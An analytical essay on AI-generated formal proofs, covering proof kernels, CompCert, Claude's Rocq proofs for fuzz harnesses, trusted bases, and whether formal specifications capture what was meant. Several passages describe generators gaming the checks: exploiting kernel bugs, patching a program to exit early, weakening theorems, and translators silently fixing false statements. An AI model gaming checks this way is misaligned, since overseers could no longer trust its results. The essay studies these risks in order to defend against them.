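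The proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, gets a similar result by a different method. Its tactics write out a complete proof, which the kernel checks. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, point out that tactics can therefore call any external tool without enlarging the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the check to be reliable. The tool can be a language model.

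Kernels have had mistakes too. In early versions of HOL, a descendant of LCF, the rules for introducing definitions looked obviously correct, but two users independently noticed that a definition could create a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the system could have "proved" anything. The developers added conditions to the rules and commissioned a mathematical check of them. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq.

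A bug in a proof checker's kernel could let a false proof pass. This is not alarming if we assume that a proof's developers are not trying to exploit such a bug, because stumbling on one by accident in a way that escapes both inspection and testing seems very unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for human developers with a reputation to protect, but weaker for a generator that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes, since its search might find a bug that nobody was looking for. So the origin of a proof can matter a little when the kernel has a bug. Checking the same proof with a separately written kernel would reduce the risk.

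### Compilers as the older version of the question

Few programmers could say why their compiler chose particular machine instructions, yet a translation error can make a carefully written program behave incorrectly. Researchers have tried both checking each translation and proving the compiler correct.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines the two approaches precisely. Write $P \approx C$ when machine code $C$ behaves as the source program $P$ prescribes. A *verified compiler* comes with a formal proof that

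$$\text{for all } P, C:\quad \mathrm{Comp}(P)=C \;\Rightarrow\; P\approx C.$$

This is a fact about the producer. In *translation validation*, nobody proves anything about the compiler. A separate program, the validator, compares each output with its source, and the validator is sound if

$$\text{for all } P, C:\quad \mathrm{Validate}(P,C)=\text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; P\approx C.$$

No program can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so a sound validator must sometimes reject correct translations.

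*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for GCC, a widely used compiler, that compares the program before and after each stage of compilation. The validator matches points in the two versions and infers what should be equal there, for instance that variable $i$ in the old version equals a certain processor register in the new one. It then checks that the code between one matched point and the next preserves those equalities. A cooperative compiler could supply the list of matches as a certificate, but Necula's validator infers it, so the compiler needs no changes.

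Not all validators aim for soundness. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for another compiler, LLVM. The tool examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss bugs, but it is designed to avoid the false alarms that make developers stop paying attention.

Leroy's project, CompCert, instead proved a compiler for most of the C language correct once and for all, in Coq. The proof covers the compiler's 14 stages one at a time, with 8 intermediate languages that each have a precise mathematical meaning. The version Leroy described took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 14% were the compiler's algorithms and 76% were the proof of correctness.

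In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran differential tests on C compilers, using randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point. CompCert's wrong-code bugs came from an unverified part and from a gap in its description of the processor's instructions. In its verified stages, they found none of the errors that they found in all the other compilers. They found no wrong code in the version under development in early 2011, after about six years of processor time. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42/72 aircraft, where for the first time its use counted towards the certification of critical avionics software.

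| | Checking each translation | Proving the compiler once |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to build | About as much as one compiler stage, for Necula's prototype | About three person-years, for Leroy's version |
| Cost each time | Compilation took four times as long | No separate check of the output for most stages |
| Guarantee | This output matches its source, if the validator is sound | Every output matches its source, within the verified stages |
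| Typical trouble | False alarms, in about 10% of functions for some optimisations | Bugs in unverified parts or in the descriptions of the languages |
| When the compiler changes | The validator often still works | Somebody has to repair the proof |

CompCert uses both methods. One stage decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, and two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register. This is a colouring problem, like colouring a map. Leroy found that the best method was difficult to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unverified version and passes the result to a small verified checker. If the check fails, compilation stops with an error.

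### Why nobody can prove a language model once

A single proof that covers everything a neural network will ever produce, as CompCert's does for a compiler, would be convenient. One obstacle is that CompCert's theorem relates two languages with exact definitions, while a request in English has no formal definition of a correct response, so there is nothing to prove.

Restricting the model to formal tasks removes that obstacle, but the theorem would still have to state that every program the model returns satisfies the specification it was given. That statement is false for today's models, which sometimes return wrong programs, and a sound proof system cannot prove a false statement.

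Even if some future model never made a mistake, people would still have to prove that it never did. Leroy wrote the verified stages of the CompCert compiler in a form chosen for reasoning about them. Training produces billions of weights with no comparable plan, and people would have to redo at least part of the proof whenever developers retrained the model. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, such as that no tiny change to a particular image will alter the label the network gives it, but this is a long way from proving that a network writes correct software.

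Leroy's analysis suggests a way round this that needs no theorem about the network. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler together with a verified validator, with an error whenever validation fails, is itself a verified compiler. The same construction works for any generator $G$ and any sound checker $V$:

$$G'(S)=\begin{cases}G(S) & \text{if } V(G(S),S)=\mathrm{PASS}\\ \text{Error} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

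Every output of $G'$ other than an error satisfies the specification $S$, which is the same kind of guarantee that CompCert gives. This holds even if the network inside is completely opaque. The construction works only where people can write $S$ down and have a sound checker for it, and it may return little except errors if the network is bad at the task.

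## What a machine-checked proof of software covers

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, combined an opaque generator with a sound checker on a large scale. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries' developers did not have to write formal specifications, because the researchers turned their existing tests into theorems.

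### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. A library doesn't run by itself, so its developers write a *fuzz harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and uses it to call the library. For a compression library, the harness might compress the bytes, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original bytes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously for open-source projects.

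Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the pipeline turns a harness into a proof:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program in machine code for RISC-V, a fairly simple processor design. It also inserts checks, known as sanitizers, that stop the program when it makes an invalid memory access. Without them, the program might silently corrupt its data and carry on.
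2. Software combines this program with a formal model of what each RISC-V instruction does and another of how Linux treats a running program. From these it writes out the claim that the program never crashes.
3. Claude searches for a proof of that claim in the proof assistant Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof.

The claim has this form, where $P$ is the compiled program:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB and every environment } e:\quad \mathrm{run}(P,x,e)\ \text{ends normally.}$$

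An environment fixes whatever the program doesn't control, such as where its data sits in memory and how Linux responds to its requests. A run that ends normally has no memory errors that the sanitizers would catch and passes all the harness's own checks. For the compression harness, the theorem therefore includes the fact that decompression restores the original data.

Fuzzing can't come close to covering all of these cases. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover them all because it works with symbols instead of particular inputs. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that lets a caller open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. Suppose the block has $c$ bytes and the library keeps a position $p$ that marks how far the caller has read. When the caller asks for $k$ bytes, the library copies $L$ bytes starting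 at $p$, and the copy stays inside the block only if

$$p+L\le c.$$

The library sets $L=\min(k,c)$. Its harness opens a block, reads once with $k=64$ and closes it. On the first read $p=0$, so the condition becomes $\min(64,c)\le c$, which is true for every block size $c$.

Real proofs are far longer, because they follow machine code and must track everything in memory. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical program had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction. The study covered 239 harnesses and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Before language models, verifying one small operating-system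 core, seL4, took roughly twenty person-years, though the seL4 team proved much more than the absence of crashes.

### When a proof gets stuck on a bug

The small library has a bug that appears when a program reads twice. Suppose the block has 64 bytes and the caller asks for 40 and then another 40. On the second read, $p=40$ and $L=\min(40,64)=40$, so the library reads up to $40+40=80$, which is 16 bytes past the end of the block. The library should use $c-p$, the number of bytes left, instead of $c$. An attempt to prove that repeated reads are safe would fail here, because the statement is false.

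When Claude found a real bug like this, it patched the library, the software generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tried to prove that instead. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Letting the generator edit the program creates a way to cheat, because a program that exits immediately never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. The proof checker stops Claude from proving a false statement, but it can't prevent this kind of cheating because a patch changes which program the statement is about.

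A theorem about a patched library also doesn't cover the copies people already have installed. Claude could not prove every target. Anthropic is publishing the specifications Claude failed to prove, along with proofs for the targets that needed no code changes. A failed proof attempt is weak evidence of a bug, since the statement may be true but hard to prove. Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with public proofs, so outsiders could recheck about a quarter of the 123.

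### What the theorems leave out

The theorems hold under conditions that the researchers stated:

- The program runs as a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time.
- The program is one self-contained file and doesn't load other libraries when it starts.
- The program has a fixed memory budget.
- The input is under 64 MB. Researchers can raise this limit, but they then have to generate the theorem again and repeat the proof.
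- The processor and Linux behave as the two formal models describe.

The result therefore doesn't cover bugs caused by threads interfering with one another, loading libraries at run time, or faulty hardware. It also doesn't cover the processors in most people's computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the researchers' remark that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM machines. Because the proof is about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler for the RISC-V program that Claude worked on, but someone who compiles the same library for a laptop still does.

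A library that returned wrong results without crashing would also satisfy the theorem, unless its harness happened to check those results.

Most importantly, each theorem covers only the calls that the harness makes. Claude could prove the small library safe for a harness that reads once, although any program that reads twice can trigger the bug. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries and found that the harnesses used 22.1% of the available functions on average. For cJSON, a common JSON library, the figure was 6.5%. They used AI agents to write new harnesses that try every legal order of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions. Theorems about these harnesses would cover much more, but they are harder to prove, because the prover has to find a fact that stays true after any number of calls, such as $p\le c$. The team also found new bugs by fuzzing the libraries with the new harnesses.

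### The trusted base, item by item

A person who relies on one of these proofs has to make two inferences after the checker accepts it:

$$V(P,S)=\mathrm{PASS}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{checker sound}\ }\ P \text{ satisfies } S \text{ in the model}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{model accurate}\ }\ P \text{ satisfies } S \text{ on a real machine.}$$

The trusted base has to secure both inferences and also make $S$ worth proving. For the Anthropic and Theorem study it has five items:

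- The harness and the exact theorem have to express what people care about, which is the question of fidelity.
- The model of RISC-V has to match what real processors do.
- The model of Linux has to match how Linux treats a running program.
- Rocq's kernel has to reject invalid proofs.
- The compiler, operating system and hardware that run Rocq have to work properly.

Claude is not on the list, and neither are the 180 million lines of proof.

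Other projects rely on more assumptions. Proving facts about source code requires a formal version of that code. The AI company Axiom derives a Lean model from the software that actually runs, a step called extraction, and a mistake there would leave the proof describing a slightly different program. The Ethereum Foundation has listed the assumptions behind Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. They include the correctness of Lean's kernel, the extraction and certain lookup tables, as well as the consistency of memory. Any *axioms* in the proofs, which are statements that Lean's kernel accepts without proof, must also be true.

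One way to judge a trusted base is to compare its size with what it supports. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved security properties of the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol. People guided one agent in writing the specifications, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification. The theorems cover how two devices agree on a secret key and how they keep changing keys afterwards. One proved property is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.

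The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. That ratio of 250 to 1 is very good, but 26,000 lines is still a lot for someone to read carefully. The proofs cover unmodified machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that most phones use, so they are closer to what people run than the RISC-V proofs are.

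The x86 processors in many laptops and servers are harder to model. Leip describes a project by the security firms Zellic and V12 that started in mid-September 2026 and produced a Lean proof about a whole x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Glibc makes even trivial programs complicated because it uses highly optimised routines that vary with the processor. The routine used here to compare two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the version in the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

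The x86 theorem holds only under many conditions, including that the processor matches the one in the researchers' test machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes. It specifies how every run that reaches the program's main part ends, but it allows a crash during glibc's start-up. This is far from covering 123 libraries, but it shows that AI-assisted proofs at this level are possible for the kind of machine people use.

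### A proved program that still crashed

Early in 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a very common compression library, in Lean and proved the result correct. The main theorem, in ordinary notation, is

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,\ell))=d$$

for all data $d$ under one gigabyte and every compression level $\ell$. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tells what happened when a programmer pointed a Claude agent at this code, known as lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on learning that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times.

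They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of the data inside it, and lean-zip used this number without comparing it to the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that Lean programs use for basic jobs such as reserving memory. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24+n$, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so anything that reaches $2^{64}$ wraps round to zero. For $n=2^{64}-1$,

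$$24+(2^{64}-1)\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}},$$

so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and the program then read a file into that space as if it were almost unlimited. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of bug that attackers often exploit to take over programs. It affected every version of Lean up to April 2026, and a malicious 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it.

Verifying the archive reader would have dealt with the first bug. No Lean theorem about lean-zip's own code would have revealed the second, because those theorems rest on the assumption that the runtime works. A proof about the compiled program would have had to deal with it, since the runtime is part of the machine code. This is perhaps the best argument for Anthropic and Theorem's more laborious approach, even though their theorems were about crashes and most did not address whether the output was right.

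### Mistakes in models and checkers

The formal models have had errors too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped prove theorems about xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its core has 8,725 RISC-V instructions, and the proof takes about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project found 11 bugs in xv6. It also found one in Sail's description of RISC-V, which is part of the project's trusted base, and one in the software that translates such descriptions into Lean.

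The work exposed these errors, but it won't always do so. If a model of the hardware wrongly forbids something that the hardware permits, a proof may go through more easily than it should, and nobody will get stuck and look for the error. Differential testing against real processors is probably a better way to find such errors. In the Anthropic study, the researchers did something similar for another result, an interpreter for part of Python that comes with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and ordinary Python. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

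Proof checkers can be wrong as well. BPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the operating system's core, is a modern successor to the packet filters that Necula and Lee verified. Some versions of BPF require a proof that the program is safe. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for such proofs that its developers proved sound. They compared it with an older, unverified checker on about 64 million deliberately altered certificates, and read by hand each step that the older checker accepted and Keel rejected. Fuzzing found five bugs in the older checker, two of which no other method had caught. Keel never crashed. The developers fuzzed it too because its soundness proof holds only if a real compiler and real memory treat its code as the proof describes.

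The mathematician Terence Tao warns that proof assistants must have no exploitable loopholes, because models trained by rewarding success are good at finding them. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) quotes Tao and describes the soundness of Lean's kernel as infrastructure for AI safety. Lean has several independently written kernels. Anyone can export a proof and check it with another kernel, or write a new kernel and submit it to a public site that compares them.

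Another tool, Lean's *comparator*, guards against a simpler trick, proving a slightly easier theorem than the one people asked for. It checks that the statement a model proved matches the one people approved. Second kernels and the comparator take little effort to use, and they make good sense for any proof from a model under pressure to succeed.

### Verifying properties, not software

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" because one can verify particular properties of a program, but never the program as such. Keles is still optimistic about formal verification in general.

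The first is about what people can review. A bug report gives a person something definite to reproduce. A proof covers every input, which is far more than a bug report covers, but a mistake in the definitions, the models or the prover can undermine it, and people find those parts the hardest to check. Verifying machine code removes some of these parts, but Keles considers what remains to be huge.

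When verifying software took years, researchers staked their reputations on the theorem, so others could assume it wasn't trivial. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and the label no longer provides that assurance.

Third, some software has no exact standard of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what the engine must do, but nobody has a formula for a comfortable seat.

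A user who heard that lean-zip was "verified" could reasonably have expected it to survive a malicious ZIP file. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Anthropic's Boris Cherny had an AI model formalise one of the company's code libraries, which led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. They welcome the result but point out that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof establishes only what its own formal model and specification express.

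A proof can still be valuable when its trusted base is imperfect. Lean's runtime had a bug, but more than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the code that lean-zip's proofs covered. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in CompCert. Proofs also often share trusted parts. All 239 harness theorems rely on the same RISC-V and Linux models, so checking those models once improves confidence in every theorem. A single mistake in them could also affect all 239, which is a good reason for reviewers to spend their time there.

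The point about effort is the strongest of the three, and it limits the argument that a result's origin need not matter. When a theorem had taken years of work, people used to infer that somebody had thought hard about what to prove. If a model writes both the theorem and the proof in an afternoon, they can't infer that, so someone has to read the theorem.

Keles's proposal is easy to follow. Instead of "verified", developers could write something like "this RISC-V build does not crash when this harness runs it on any input under 64 MB, assuming these models of the processor and Linux". That is less catchy, but lean-zip's users could have seen from such a statement that nobody had proved anything about reading ZIP archives.

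## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker can accept a proof of a theorem that nobody wanted, so people who rely on the proof have to know what the theorem means. Meeting the written specification is not enough if the specification doesn't capture what the person meant. Software can often decide whether a result meets the specification, but Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, holds that no procedure can establish that the specification captures what was meant, although a single concrete example can show that it doesn't.

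Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the model also writes a specification that only requires the result $r$ to satisfy $r\ge 0$. A function that always returns 0 conforms to this. Given 5, 3, 7 it returns 0, and a sound checker will accept the proof. A better specification for a list $xs$ is

$$r \in xs \quad\text{and}\quad r \ge x \text{ for every } x \in xs.$$

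Both halves are needed. A million would pass as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 without the first half, and 3 would pass without the second. The weak version also rejects some correct answers, such as −1 for the largest of −3 and −1, because −1 is below zero.

Even the better version doesn't settle what the function should do with an empty list. Such a list has no largest number, so no function can satisfy the conditions for it. The function could reject empty lists, report an error or return a special value, and only the person who wants the function can choose.

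### How little a "verified" label can cover

The weak specification comes from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, a study of programs that models write in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a line starting with `ensures` makes a claim about a method's result, which the verifier then tries to prove. The faulty function looks roughly like this:

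```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

If a method has no `ensures` line, Dafny still proves some useful things, such as that the method finishes, but it proves nothing about the answer.

Vempaty and colleagues argue that people often report one number, the share of programs the verifier accepted, when three things are at stake:

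- The verifier accepts the program.
- At least one `ensures` line refers to a predicate or function from the separate specification. An automatic check can confirm this in under 10 milliseconds.
- The specification captures what the person asked for.

The function above passes the first two and fails the last.

To see how much these differ, they rebuilt Li and colleagues' pipeline, in which a model solves a problem in Dafny and software translates the solution into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming problems, ten times per problem. The shares in the last two rows are out of only the programs that Dafny accepted.

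| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It had any `ensures` line | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| An `ensures` line referred to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

So the verifier had proved nothing about the answer for about nine in ten accepted programs. Li's pipeline was never meant to prove more, so this is not a defect in it. Its prompt contained an example that had no `ensures` line but did list expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model probably copied that pattern, though Vempaty and colleagues did not test this separately. Most of the code was fine, and 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the 99.1% figure gave almost no reason to expect that.

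Vempaty and colleagues warn that the 1.9% figure is easy to misread. A missing reference does not show that a proof is empty. The line `ensures r == 2 * x` makes a meaningful claim but fails the automatic check because it names nothing from the specification, so the true share of worthwhile proofs could be higher than 1.9%. The check also passes a predicate that is always true. The middle row is probably the safer one to quote. All the results come from a single family of models.

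Their own pipeline, VCG, divides the work among seven agents and rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of problems in the programming language Rust, where every component had to come with a proof, some programs still failed hidden tests:

- On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed, or 11.48%.
- On problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed, or 14.82%.

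A weak specification could explain a failure, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that the cause could also be the translation into Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or a mistake in the tests. They did not separate these causes.

They tested the specifications more directly with a tool called Post2Exe, which turns a specification into a small program and checks whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. For the function above, it would show that the specification accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. They applied this and some related checks to 1,316 VeriContest programs that had a proof and had passed the hidden tests, and only 535 passed. Many correct programs apparently came with poor specifications, which do no harm until somebody edits the program and trusts the verifier to catch mistakes.

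### A true theorem with a different proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't verify the written proof because it doesn't follow the same argument.

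One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, an intermediate step. It concerns a function $F$ on a surface that wraps around in both directions, and the operator

$$N=(\sqrt2-1)\,\partial_1+\partial_2,$$

which measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. The lemma bounds $N^{-1}F$, the function whose rate of change in that direction is $F$. Write $\|G\|_{C^r}$ for the largest size that $G$ and its derivatives up to order $r$ reach. The two versions are

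$$\text{paper: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The Lean bound is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of $F$.

The extra derivative comes from the method of proof. Both arguments break $F$ into waves with frequencies $k=(k_1,k_2)$. Undoing $N$ means dividing each wave by a multiple of $(\sqrt2-1)k_1+k_2$, which can get close to zero, and the division may enlarge the wave by a factor of about $1+|k|$. Taking $m$ derivatives contributes another $(1+|k|)^m$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$, so the total for each wave is about

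$$(1+|k|)^{m}\cdot(1+|k|)\cdot(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}=(1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

Summing this over all pairs of whole numbers gives a finite result, which is all the paper needs. The Lean proof instead uses an auxiliary result that requires terms shrinking like the fourth power, which takes one more derivative.

The difference doesn't matter for the blow-up theorem, because its functions are smooth and so have the five derivatives the Lean proof uses. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another paper can rely only on the written argument.

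In a larger mismatch, the paper bounds a quantity involving pressure in terms of one measure of the flow, while the Lean version uses an additional measure and a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

They illustrate this with a school-level example. Let $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$, and suppose someone wants to show that $p(x)\ge0$ for $x\ge-1$. A wrong proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are non-negative. At $x=0$ this product is −1, while $p(0)=1$. They gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true and Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the person's own argument is still wrong.

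When a model revises its Lean code until the checker accepts it, nothing requires the final code to follow the model's original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the model has to abandon it to pass the check.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes two ways a formal version can be faithful to the original. A formal version is *statement-faithful* if it has the same objects, assumptions and conclusion as the original claim, including every number and the order of phrases like "for every" and "there is". Everything the claim mentions must also exist. A formal version is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's argument.

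Someone who only wants to know whether a result is true needs only statement fidelity. Most users of verified software are in this position, since they don't care how the proof went. An author checking their own derivation also needs the formal proof to match the written one, as does anyone who plans to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues are right that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other, but a reader who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up can rely on the Lean theorem, provided its final statement is faithful.

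### What the undecidability result rules out

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can translate every text into Lean faithfully, or even always report when it can't.

They imagine a textbook that defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets $r=1/(n+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n$ exists. Take the equation

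$$x_1+x_2-n=0.$$

It has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1=n$ and $x_2=0$, so there is no smallest $n$ without a solution, and $r$ doesn't exist. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the statement.

Lean won't flag this, because its standard function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore ends up with $n=0$ and $r=1$, and Lean accepts the identity, which is true for 1.

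In this example the problem is easy to spot. But for equations with nine or more unknowns besides $n$, no program can always work out whether $n$ exists, even with access to an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. More elaborate definitions of the same kind make the task harder still, without limit.

The theorem is correct, but, like Rice's theorem, it is about a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible input. A person can still check one short statement, and can see that $r\ge0$ is a poor definition of the largest number in a list without solving a hard equation. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "unclear", or to one that writes "assuming $n$ exists" into the formal statement for a person to look at.

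Eigner and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to keep a human involved. This seems a weak reason, since people have no general method for these equations either. A better reason is that people know what they meant and often haven't written all of it down.

Practical failures are more worrying than the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues report that in spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon objected. Meta's researchers had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy wrote that every formalised statement they had looked at contained a fatal error. The project had included checks on whether the Lean statements kept the intended meaning, but other AI models did most of them.

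### When the specification is the artifact

People can check a program written by a model against a specification, but if a model writes the specification, there is nothing formal left to check it against. Someone could write a second specification and prove the two equivalent, but they would then need to know that the second one is right. At some point a person has to read a formal statement and decide whether it is what they want.

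The argument that a result's origin need not matter is weakest here because it depends on a sound checker, and none exists for whether a formal statement says what was meant. The generator's tendencies therefore affect how likely a mistake is to go undetected.

Tolmach and Klaus collect evidence about these habits. One example starts from the deliberately wrong step that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. The right answer is 45, since $3^{x+2}=9\cdot3^x$. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean turned this into a theorem in which $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and an impossible assumption implies anything, so the false step became provable. The researchers who reported this example found this sort of silent correction in every specially trained translator they tested, and it was worst in those that handled correct statements best.

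In another cited study, an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful. If these figures are typical, about a third of the statements that Lean accepts as well-formed are unfaithful in some way.

Specifications of existing software have similar problems, but more can be done about them. Researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the original paper on the method, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications of this kind by leading models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code. People can find such mismatches by running differential tests between the specification and the software, but they can't do this for a specification of what somebody wants, because there is nothing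 independent to compare it with.

Whether it is realistic to expect people to read formal statements depends on how complex the statements are and how many there are. The statement for a program that finds the largest number in a list has two short conditions. A statement about a queue that several programs use at once is harder, because somebody has to decide whether items must come out in order, whether the computer may run out of memory, and which operations can interrupt one another. Kleppmann's view that the risk of mistranslation is manageable seems right when the statement is short and its author reads it, but doubtful when a model writes thousands of statements in a week.

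Settling the statement before the proof search begins helps a good deal. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. The Lean project's public leaderboard for AI provers avoids this by having people review each new problem before adding it to the benchmark. Lean's comparator then checks submitted proofs against the approved statements.

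### Aids for the person who has to judge

Eigner and colleagues set out a procedure for checking fidelity, which they call a fidelity audit. The auditor, a person or a model, first records the claim in the author's words and every possible reading of any ambiguous part, so that neither can change later. The procedure then forbids ten acts unless a human approves them, such as replacing the statement with an easier one or quietly repairing the author's argument.

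The auditor sees only the fixed claim, the source text and the final formal versions, not the reasoning of whoever wrote them. The auditor extracts the claims from the source again and works out which formal version checks which claim. The auditor then looks for known traps, such as Lean's default value for an empty set, before running two tests of meaning, reading back and perturbation. Each claim gets one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. A human decides what to do about every mismatch.

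**Reading back** means translating the formal statement literally into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original claim. The weak specification would become "the result is zero or more", which clearly isn't about the largest number. The method can fail if the translation back isn't faithful, a weakness that Bastounis and colleagues also identify. A model that has been given the request might write "the result is the largest number in the list" based on the request rather than the formal statement. It is safer to use a model that has never been given the request, or a person who can read the notation.

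**Perturbation** means changing one assumption, number or piece of data and running the check again. If the check still passes when the change should matter, the proof never used that item. In the false theorem about powers of 3, the statement is still provable after changing 51 to 52, which shows that something is wrong with the assumptions. The check also still passes if the function that always returns 0 is changed to return 1. Perturbation can find conditions that have no effect, but not conditions that the author forgot to include.

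No matter how careful the audit is, it leaves some questions for the author. Eigner and colleagues ran their tools on the claim that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$, for $x\ge0$, is 0.37. The exact maximum is $1/e=0.36788\ldots$, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The software separated these two readings, and Lean refuted the first and proved the second, but the author still has to choose between them.

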